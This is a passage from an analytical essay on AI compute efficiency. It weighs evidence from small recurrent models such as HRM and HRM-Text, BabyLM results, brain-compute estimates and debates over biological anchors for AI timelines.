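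The two-speed hierarchy contributed little to HRM's performance. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the method, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and made the fast one twice as deep. The modified model solved Sudokus about as well as the original and trained in less than half the time. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a plain transformer that repeats its layers slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku, while networks that make only one pass did much worse.

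Repetition improves performance. In ARC Prize's experiments, going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from repetition during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both could use only one round on the test. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a public copy of the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 38.25% after its first pass and 40.5% after its last.

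Much of the ARC score also comes from training on the test puzzles' own examples. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the example pairs, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with which number. This isn't cheating, because the answers stay hidden, but the model can't attempt a new puzzle until it has been trained on that puzzle's examples. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the 400 puzzles in the public test, without the other 560 it normally learns from, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full method. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the Tiny Recursive Model the wrong identification numbers, its score fell from 40% to zero. They also found that about 11 of the 40 points depended on running the model on 1,000 variants of each puzzle and taking the most common answer.

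HRM is a poor example of the fast learner that Byrnes and Sutskever have in mind, because it needs a training run before it can solve ARC puzzles, whereas a person works out a puzzle's rule on the spot.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) concludes that each of HRM's repeated passes is more like a new guess than a step in an argument. The answer improves gradually only on average. On a single hard Sudoku, the error usually stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once, or never does. HRM also made mistakes on easy puzzles. It stayed on the right answer only about 75% of the time when a single row or cell was blank, and it sometimes failed with just one cell to fill in.

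Ren and Liu then used this to raise the model's accuracy on hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 96.9%. They added easier puzzles to the training data and generated more guesses by varying both the inputs and the model. I don't think guessing makes the result worthless, since people also guess when they get stuck on a Sudoku. But a method that depends on many attempts is most useful where a right answer is easy to recognise, and for most of what people ask a language model, it isn't.

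### HRM-Text

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is Sapient's attempt to make the same design work for language. Sapient trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch in 46 hours on 16 H100s, which costs $1,472 at $2 per chip-hour. The model trained on 60 billion tokens, drawn from 40 billion unique tokens.

The usual rule for training compute gives too low a figure here, because the model uses its parameters several times per token. HRM-Text runs its two modules eight times in all, and each module holds half of the parameters, so a forward pass costs four times as much as in an ordinary transformer of the same size. When adjusting the parameters, the developers trace errors back through at most five of the eight runs, which costs 2.5 times as much as usual. The six in the usual rule therefore becomes

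2 × 4 + 4 × 2.5 = 18

and the training compute is about 18 × 10^9 × 6 × 10^10, or 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Wang and colleagues give 1.0 × 10^21. The number of chip-hours is consistent with this if the chips ran at around 40% of their top speed, which is normal.

HRM-Text was compared with six open models. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday event.

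| Model | Compute (10^21 FLOP) | MMLU (%) | MATH (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 1 | 60.7 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 59.6 | 24.2 | 77.2 |
| Huginn 3.5B | 127 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 162 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 252 | 65.8 | 40.0 | 72.7 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 259 | 67.4 | 22.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 432 | 64.5 | 34.2 | 64.6 |

HRM-Text scores highest on MATH and in the middle of the group on MMLU, with 96 to 432 times less compute than the other models. Taken at face value, this is about the hundredfold reduction that the catch-up claim requires, or more.

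The larger ratios are partly due to how the other developers chose to use their compute. Qwen3.5 2B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 18,000 per parameter, while HRM-Text was trained on 60 per parameter. Training a small model on so many tokens takes extra compute, but the model then takes little compute to run. HRM-Text uses less compute in training but more to run, about as much per token as an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters.

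Huginn, another recurrent-depth language model, has more than three times as many parameters as HRM-Text and used 127 times the training compute, yet it scored only 31.4% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Repeated passes therefore aren't enough by themselves, and something else must explain most of the difference between the two models.

### Dividing the credit

Wang and colleagues tested this by training plain transformers and HRMs on the same data with the same compute, and changing the training method in two steps.

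In the first step, they stopped training the model to predict the questions. Ordinary pretraining counts errors on every token, but a model that answers questions never needs to produce the question itself. In the second step, they let every word of the question take in the words after it as well as those before it. GPT-3's developers had suggested this kind of two-way reading in 2020. Neither idea is new, and neither requires a recurrent model. The results on MMLU were:

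| Training method | Plain transformer (%) | HRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors counted on questions and answers | 40.6 | 43.7 |
| Errors counted on answers only | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Answers only, with two-way reading of the question | 53.2 | 60.7 |

The score rises by about 20 points from the plain transformer at the top left to HRM-Text at the bottom right. The architecture contributes 7.6 of those points if it changes last but only 3.1 if it changes first, because two-way reading helps the HRM nearly twice as much as it helps the transformer. On MATH, the order matters less, and the architecture contributes 7 to 9 of the 21 points gained.

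Even the 7.6-point lead overstates the new architecture's advantage. The plain transformer in the table has 1 billion parameters, so it had to train on nearly three times as many tokens to use the same compute, and many of those tokens were repeats. A transformer with 3 billion parameters uses the same compute better and scored 56.7% on MMLU, four points behind HRM-Text.

That 3-billion-parameter transformer is the most informative model in the study because its architecture is conventional, yet it came within 1.3 points of Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU with almost 150 times less compute. So nearly all of the reduction in compute on this test comes from the data and the training method. Similarly, the new architecture of Chen and colleagues' model explained only a small part of its advantage over GPT-3.

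Other recurrent designs fit the same pattern. Wang and colleagues found that these designs generally beat transformers with the same number of parameters, but did not consistently beat larger transformers with the same training compute. Repeating layers is a good way to save memory, but it saves much less compute because every repetition must be computed.

The model at the top left of the table, a plain transformer trained with the most ordinary method, scored 40.6% on MMLU with about 10^21 FLOP. The first OpenLLaMA model to beat chance had needed 50 times as much compute. The data alone moved the threshold for this supposedly emergent ability below 10^21 FLOP, without any change to the architecture.

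### What the data inherits from larger models

HRM-Text was trained only on questions or instructions paired with answers, not on raw web text. Larger language models wrote many of those answers, so HRM-Text indirectly benefited from some of the compute used to train those models, through distillation.

Wang and colleagues label the datasets with synthetic answers but don't name the models that produced them. The labelled sets are:

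- SYNTH, which consists of rewritten Wikipedia articles (21.7 billion tokens)
- five collections of maths and reasoning problems (6.8 billion)
- AceReason and OpenThoughts2, two sets of worked solutions (2.4 billion)
- a set of textbook exercises (0.4 billion).

That is about 18% of the 176.5 billion tokens they collected. They then limited how much they took from the biggest sources, including SYNTH. If documents within each source are of similar length, synthetic datasets supply about 12 billion of the 40 billion tokens used, or nearly a third. Most of the rest comes from older collections of language tasks, and from maths problems and puzzles that ordinary programs can generate.

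At least one teacher was very large. Nvidia's researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to write the solutions in OpenMathInstruct 2, one of the five maths collections. Meta trained that model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 38,000 times the compute used to train HRM-Text.

How much of this to charge to HRM-Text depends on the question. Somebody who wants to know what it costs to build such a model today can ignore the teachers, because the datasets are free to download. A stricter accountant would add the compute used to write the answers. At two operations per parameter per token, writing all 6.8 billion tokens of maths and reasoning with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken

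2 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 6.8 × 10^9 ≈ 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is more than five times the compute of HRM-Text's own training run. Including it would reduce the savings from 96- to 432-fold to about 15- to 66-fold. (The real figure could be lower, because smaller models or people wrote some of the answers, or higher, because developers often generate several answers and throw most away. The rival models may also have learned from synthetic text.)

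Counting all of a teacher's training compute as part of HRM-Text's would eliminate the saving. That seems too harsh for a model that copies known abilities, since thousands of other projects use the same teachers. But it is the right way to assess the small-first claim, because there is no teacher for an ability that no model has yet.

The architecture's four-point lead can't come from the teacher models, because the transformers in the comparison were trained on the same data. Nobody has tested how the models would do without the synthetic datasets. Wang and colleagues removed the long reasoning traces from AceReason and OpenThoughts2 because they wanted the model to reason internally, but kept the finished solutions.

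### Practice questions and missing facts

HRM-Text's training data also looks unusually similar to its tests. The largest source, FLAN, turns older language datasets into instructions. It includes official practice questions for several tests on which Wang and colleagues report results, such as DROP (questions about a passage) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). Another source, OpenMathInstruct 2, builds on practice problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on practice questions is legitimate, but a model trained on them throughout its training should be expected to do well on the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that increasing the share of exam questions in the training data could raise a small model's MMLU score as much as tripling its size.

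A worse problem would be contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Wang and colleagues searched the training data for runs of 13 and 20 tokens that matched test questions, and checked whether the model did better on questions with a lot of overlap. They found a significant effect only on DROP, and only with 13-token runs. Almost a third of DROP's questions overlapped heavily with the training data, and the model scored 85.5% on those, compared with 81.1% on the clean ones. The difference is small, and 81.1% would still be the best score in the comparison. But the search can't detect test questions that a teacher model has reworded, so it doesn't rule out contamination through synthetic data.

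The scores suggest that HRM-Text is better at reasoning than at recalling facts. It beats all six rivals on MATH but trails Olmo 3, Ouro and Qwen3.5 on MMLU, which requires more factual knowledge. It ranks even lower on HellaSwag, where five of the six, including Huginn, score higher. Models trained on a lot of ordinary text seem to have an advantage there. Wang and colleagues accept that factual coverage depends more on scale and breadth of data, and they suggest pairing a small reasoning model with a separate store of knowledge. This makes sense for a model that can hold only about 250 megabytes of facts. None of the eight tests requires the model to recall an obscure fact without a passage or a list of options, and I expect it would do badly on one that did.

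### Results from other groups

A team from Renmin University, Baidu and elsewhere has used HRM-Text's code and data to train a model of its own. Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVL*, added 15 billion tokens of their own text, then taught the model to answer questions about images. They compared it with ordinary transformers that had the same training data:

| Model | Compute (10^21 FLOP) | General image questions, MMStar (%) | Photos, RealWorldQA (%) | Charts, ChartQA (%) | Maths with diagrams, MathVision (%) |
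|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopVL | 2.5 | 63.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 38.5 |
| Transformer, 1 billion parameters | 0.9 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 30.6 |
| Transformer, 4 billion parameters (deep) | 2.9 | 61.3 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 35.9 |

LoopVL is far better than the transformer of the same size, but that transformer used much less compute. LoopVL scored higher than two 4-billion-parameter transformers that used slightly more compute on five of eight tests, mostly by a few points. This is good evidence that the architecture works for researchers outside Sapient, and it is consistent with Sapient's finding that the advantage at equal compute is modest. It doesn't replicate the scores on MMLU and MATH, because Qian and colleagues tested other things.

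The trained model did worse when it ran for more than the two cycles used in training. Its score on MMStar fell from 63.5% with two cycles to 58.2% with three and 24.0% with four. So more cycles don't automatically improve a recurrent-depth model the way more search improves a chess program.

In a much smaller experiment, *CosmicFish-HRM*, Lakkapragada (2026) put an HRM core into an 83-million-parameter language model and trained it on ordinary text. It scored 26.2% on HellaSwag, barely above chance and slightly below Lakkapragada's earlier 90-million-parameter model without the core. He suspects that the core takes up too much of such a small network. Judging by the number and size of its training steps, the model was trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens, so the result is weak evidence against the design, but it fits the view that HRM-Text owes most of its success to its data.

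*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a system for ARC puzzles from Pathway, another AI company. The system stores what it learns from a puzzle's examples in a recurrent memory, then works on the answer through repeated passes without writing out its reasoning. Unlike HRM, it doesn't need to be trained on each puzzle first. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that the model has 150 million parameters and scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at $0.0007 per puzzle. HRM cost ARC Prize $1.48 per puzzle, but that included training.

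BDH-CQ's score is lower than HRM's or the Tiny Recursive Model's on the public puzzles. Its selling point is its low running cost. The newsletter *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, whose writer had received material from Pathway, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting scored 34.2% at 11 times the cost. This compares the cost of running the models, not the compute needed to train them. BDH-CQ is also still limited to solving puzzles, and Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* lists ARC-AGI-2, general language and mathematics as future work.

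### Catching up, leading and generality

The evidence supports the catch-up claim. In 2021, DeepMind's Gopher set a record on MMLU with a score of 60%. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. HRM-Text reached the same score less than five years later with about 500 times less compute. The 3-billion-parameter transformer got most of the way there, so the claim would hold even if the HRM architecture contributed nothing. HRM-Text may not be as capable as Gopher overall, because an exam score covers less than the knowledge and fluency that Gopher picked up from general text.

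Sudoku is the best evidence that small models can gain an ability before large ones do. In mid-2025, HRM solved 55% of very hard puzzles, while the leading language models in the comparison solved none. But ordinary software had been solving Sudokus for decades, and a language model could have written such a program, so there was little reason to train a frontier model to fill in the grid directly. On ARC-AGI, where large developers were trying to do well, Grok 4 was already well ahead of both tiny networks. HRM-Text was behind frontier models on everything from its release.

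The puzzle solvers don't support the generality claim. They need separate training for each kind of puzzle, and the version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best on Sudokus scored zero on mazes. HRM-Text is more general, because a single model handles exam questions, reading comprehension, common sense and maths. It could count as general-purpose in law, depending on how the law defines the term. Its published tests don't cover programming, translation or long documents, and it can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, about 3,000 words.

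All of these models are far behind the frontier of late 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, the tiny networks score below 10%, while frontier models score 70 to 80%, according to *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an unsigned online book. HRM-Text used about 940,000 times less compute than GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used. Wang and colleagues compared HRM-Text only with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they have not trained an HRM with more than 1 billion. Scaling up a recurrent design can also make training unstable, as happened when they enlarged the Tiny Recursive Model to 1 billion parameters and cut its repetitions to keep the compute the same.

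## What the human brain shows about the compute required

Every small model built so far is much less capable than a person, yet a person learns without reading anything close to the whole internet. People who expect a cheap general learning algorithm, as Byrnes does, therefore point to the brain. Their argument goes like this:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. It does a limited amount of computation and learns from little data.
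3. A computer program can do whatever the brain does.
4. So some program can become generally intelligent with that much computation and data.

The first premise holds if "generally intelligent" means able to learn almost any job. But a large language model stores more facts than any one person knows, so the brain is weaker evidence about a model that must contain all that knowledge in advance. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the third premise. They disagree mostly about the second and about how the conclusion can be used.

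### How much computation a brain does

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. He put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 at under 10%.

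*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) shows how the range comes from counting signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

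Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from programs that imitate the retina or the visual cortex, but he gave this method less weight. He calculated how much computation the brain's energy supply could physically support, and treated the result as an upper limit. He warns that the science is "very far from settled" and that the experts he talked to may have leaned towards low numbers.

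Byrnes thinks 10^14 is already a very conservative upper bound, since he prefers the low end of the range for synapses and firing rates, and one operation per signal. He also argues that imitating a machine's parts takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Similarly, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A 25-megahertz PC could imitate it well enough to play the games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Byrnes would therefore lower the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he can't justify the exact number.

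His upper bound is close to the top speed of an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card from 2022, so he expects one card to be enough to run a human-level system. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the card reaches this speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, while few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. A program that updated all 10^14 synapses a hundred times a second would do 10^16 operations a second, while one that dealt only with active synapses, at 0.1 signals per synapse per second, would handle 10^13 signals a second.

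Byrnes has also become less sure about memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. He raised that limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new limit is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, but he stands by his overall estimate.

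### Thirty years of computation

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 by the age of 30. The other estimates scale in the same way:

| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Source of the figure | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 94,000 times less |
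| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | 9,400 times less |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 10^24 | 940 times less |
| 10^17 | high end of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | 9 times less |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith: under 10% likely to be too little | 10^30 | 1,000 times more |

A person counts as "much smaller" than GPT-6 Astra only if the brain performs fewer than about 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith's central estimate is a tenth of that, but the top of his range exceeds it. So the brain is probably a general learner that needs a hundredth of today's frontier compute, though the evidence leaves real room for doubt.

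At the central estimate of the brain's compute, GPT-3's training run used as much compute as a brain does in about ten years, GPT-6 Astra's as much as in nearly 30,000 years, and HRM-Text's as much as in about 12 days. Google's PaLM had used 80 years' worth by 2022, yet it was far less capable than an educated adult at most jobs. If Carlsmith is roughly right, AI in 2022 had enough compute but lacked a better algorithm, and more compute can at best make up for that.

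Multiplying by 30 years also assumes that a machine could learn as quickly as a person, which present methods are far from achieving. Byrnes points out that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. He cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. A machine that needs no more computation than a brain to think could still need an extremely large amount to train.

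One possible explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, is that a brain has the capacity to learn far more than it can in a lifetime. Under the scaling laws for language models, a network the size of a brain should train for millions of years. Byrnes doubts that this is most of the explanation, because people's skills tend to level off long before the end of their lives. If Shulman is right, though, a smaller network trained for much longer might reach the same ability with less compute than a person uses.

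### A hundred million words

Children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to the website of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition for small language models. The competition limits training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track, to test what a model can learn from a childhood's worth of language.

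A language model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears can learn a good deal of grammar. The BLiMP test uses pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the entries scored below both Llama and humans.

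The models learn much less about the world. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge such as physical and social relations, guessing scores about 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best score on the 100-million-word leaderboard at the time was 59.54%. Grammar scores in 2026 have also been modest. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score in the same track on BLiMP, an English grammar test, was 80.75% in early May.

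BabyLM models can't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is a more serious gap if the aim is general intelligence. The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompting in 2025, but dropped the plan because the models had seen too little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the internal mechanism for this kind of learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, many times what a child needs.

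Progress has also been uneven. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry of 2025 scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while versions of the previous year's winner scored up to 63.0. Many teams tried training on easy text first, as parents do with children, but changes to the architecture or training objective worked better.

It would be a mistake to conclude that human-like learning is impossible on this much text, because the models get a child's data without a child's compute. The organisers' main 100-million-word baseline has about 120 million parameters and processes about 1.6 billion tokens over ten passes through the text. By the usual rule, training it takes

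6 × 1.2 × 10^8 × 1.6 × 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 4 × 10^23 operations in 13 years, about 350,000 times more. That is about 4 × 10^15 operations for each word the child hears, while GPT-3 used about 10^12 per token in training. Most of a child's computation has nothing to do with words, but the brain may well learn from little data partly by doing a lot of computation.

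Nobody knows how to make a language model do the same. The rules limit how often a model may see its data, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they don't limit FLOP, so a team can do far more computation on each word, for instance by repeating layers. Yet in the 2025 results, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and scores in either text-only track.

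Children also see, touch and move things, so a word count greatly understates what they have to learn from. BabyLM's 2025 image track tried to include some of this experience by providing 2.9 million pictures, but it attracted only one entry. That entry scored 26.7 on the visual tests, against 49.3 and 49.7 for the organisers' own older models. The organisers suspect that the fixed image encodings they supplied were part of the problem. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects. But children who are born blind still learn to talk and reason, so pictures can't be essential.

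This objection weakens the claim about data much more than the claim about compute. The 10^24 figure covers the whole brain, including everything it does to see, feel and move. Even if children need all that experience to become intelligent, the total already includes the compute used to process it.

### What evolution had already paid for

Thirty years may be too short a period to count, because a newborn inherits the result of evolution, which selected among enormous numbers of nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. If that selection amounts to a long training run before birth, 10^24 FLOP covers only the last stage of training.

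Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated the total computation done over the course of evolution in a 2020 report on when to expect transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time, each doing as much computation on average as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons, the total comes to about 10^41 FLOP, or 100 trillion times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That works out at about 5,000 operations per second for each animal. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that even this total may be too low for anyone who wants to repeat the process on a computer, because it leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment.

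The usual reply is that evolution can't have passed on much. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Even if all of it described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Parents must therefore pass on something much more compact than trained connections, such as the brain's layout, learning rules and basic drives. Byrnes accepts that some of this is finely tuned, but thinks a small team of programmers could work it out by trial and error.

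The reply is a good one, but 750 megabytes is as much as a 3-billion-parameter language model can store at 2 bits per parameter. Even a short message can be very hard to find. Guessing a 20-character password, which takes up only 20 bytes, could take longer than the age of the universe. So the small genome shows that the design of a learner that needs little compute can fit in a reasonable amount of space, but it doesn't show how much searching it would take to discover that design.

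The compute needed to find a brain-like algorithm is separate from the compute needed to train a system with it. Every human born today benefits from evolution's search without repeating it. Similarly, once somebody had a brain-like algorithm, others could train a system with the compute a brain uses in one lifetime. The estimate of evolution's compute is therefore a much better argument against finding such an algorithm soon than against the idea that it would need little compute.

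Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10%. Her other estimates, for a developer using the methods of 2020, show how much depends on what one takes from the brain:

| Assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training takes about as much computation as growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network that needs 1 second to 17 minutes of experience to tell whether a change helped | 10^32 | 15% |
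| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and years of experience per lesson | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days of experience | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years of experience | 10^37 | 20% |
| Training takes as much computation as evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every estimate is too low. Cotra's figure for the compute a brain uses while growing up is 10,000 times higher than the 10^24 given by the simple calculation. She raised it partly because engineers usually do worse than nature. She also noted that a low figure would have implied a good chance of getting transformative AI from roughly the compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, but AlphaStar wasn't close to transformative. Both points are reasons to doubt that the methods of 2020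 could match a brain, but not that a better method could.

### Why the brain can't supply a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected Cotra's approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue that places her report in a line of failed forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain does 10^13 operations a second. He predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers passed that speed years earlier, but human-level AI didn't follow. Ray Kurzweil later chose 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and someone on the internet added up the computation in evolution and got about 10^43 operations.

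Yudkowsky's main objection is that the compute needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know. Biology provides one data point, from a process that used no knowledge and worked in a completely different way. He makes an analogy to energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers first had 20 watts available. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he expects the same is true of computation.

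This is an argument against forecasting. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind could run on very little compute, and he is confident that a good enough designer could build one that needs fewer operations than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in about half a second can take no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by running billions of neurons at once. A computer can do a billion steps one after another, and some problems take much less computation to solve that way. He adds that brains use something like half a million times the theoretical minimum energy for their computation, and he sees no reason to expect their software to be perfect either.

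In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful, because he reads the estimates as limits on what to expect. The failure of Moravec's date matters less if the estimates are read this way, since an upper limit can be sound even if the real answer is far below it.

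Cotra's supporters can also cite later events. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, compared her assumptions with what had happened since. She had been close on spending and chip prices, but had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, while Epoch AI's later figure was 200%. When another forecaster put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of her model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander concludes that the method was mostly sound, and notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not arrived.

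Alexander's result also supports Yudkowsky, because the estimate that turned out to be wrong was how fast better knowledge reduces the compute required. Yudkowsky had questioned that estimate, writing that if methods improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with 2017 designs and only about twice the compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest he was right to find this implausible, because even their tiny LSTMs needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as a transformer.

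Carlsmith himself warned that the right software "may be very hard to create" and that his numbers don't imply human-level AI any time soon. Yudkowsky's guesses imply an even wider gap between what is possible and what will happen soon. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he says he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI to run on a 1995 home computer, but he doesn't know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

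## Whether a breakthrough can be found without large compute

Even if an algorithm that needs little compute exists, someone still has to find it. Past discoveries give some idea of how much compute that search takes, though AI systems have begun to design experiments, which could change the amount.

### Advances that need scale to pay off

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides improvements into compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large training runs but do little for small ones or make them worse.

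Layer normalization, introduced in 2016, has been classed as compute-independent. It rescales the numbers inside a network separately for each input. In an early test on an LSTM, it cut training steps by about 40%, and modern language models still use it or a close variant.

Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, is a technique whose main benefit matters mostly in large models. A transformer looks back at earlier tokens through several "heads", and each head normally stores its own data on every token. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one set of data, which saves memory. In the original translation tests, this barely changed the quality or the training time. Memory wasn't a pressing problem in models that small, so developers were slow to adopt the technique. In large models the stored data takes up a lot of memory, and PaLM and others use multi-query attention to reduce it.

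Sanderson and colleagues then tested several methods on small copies of GPT-2:

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of representing the order of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which looks back at only some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

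As expected, the last two methods made the smaller model worse and had little effect on the larger one. But the "compute-independent" gains also changed with scale. Josephson, a co-author, separately reported a 3.5-fold combined gain, which fell by almost half when the model doubled in size.

These are short runs at two nearby sizes, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. In the larger model, both attention methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the study's definition should give them a gain of at least 1. Multi-query attention is also an awkward example for studying training compute, because its main benefit comes after training, when it made generating text about 12 times faster in the original tests.

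Josephson estimates from this work that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and argues that a company with a lot of compute can recognise valuable methods that look useless to everybody else. The 99% depends on how one adds up the gains. If the study's estimated gains for individual methods multiply, compute-dependent advances make up 86 to 89% of the total on a log scale, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found for scale-dependent changes. Josephson also concedes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances his team could find were the transformer and some of its derivatives.

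This argument has a gap, because a method that needs a great deal of compute to be worth using can still take very little to invent. Sanderson and colleagues classify methods by the scale of compute at which their benefits become large, and they note that people often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments. The basic idea of mixture-of-experts models, for example, dates from 1991.

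### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how much hardware was used.

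| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Compared with training GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2016 | 9 × 10^18 | 35,000 times less |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 7,900 times less |
| AdamW optimiser | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 18,000 times less |
| RMSNorm, a relative of layer normalization | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2,300 times less |
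| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 500 times less |

The transformer is by far the most important entry. It is the standard example of an advance that needs scale, but its inventors tested it on a single machine with eight chips. One modern H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat all their experiments in little more than a day. The design's advantage was already clear at that scale, where Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it matched the best translation systems of its day with 20 to 50 times less compute.

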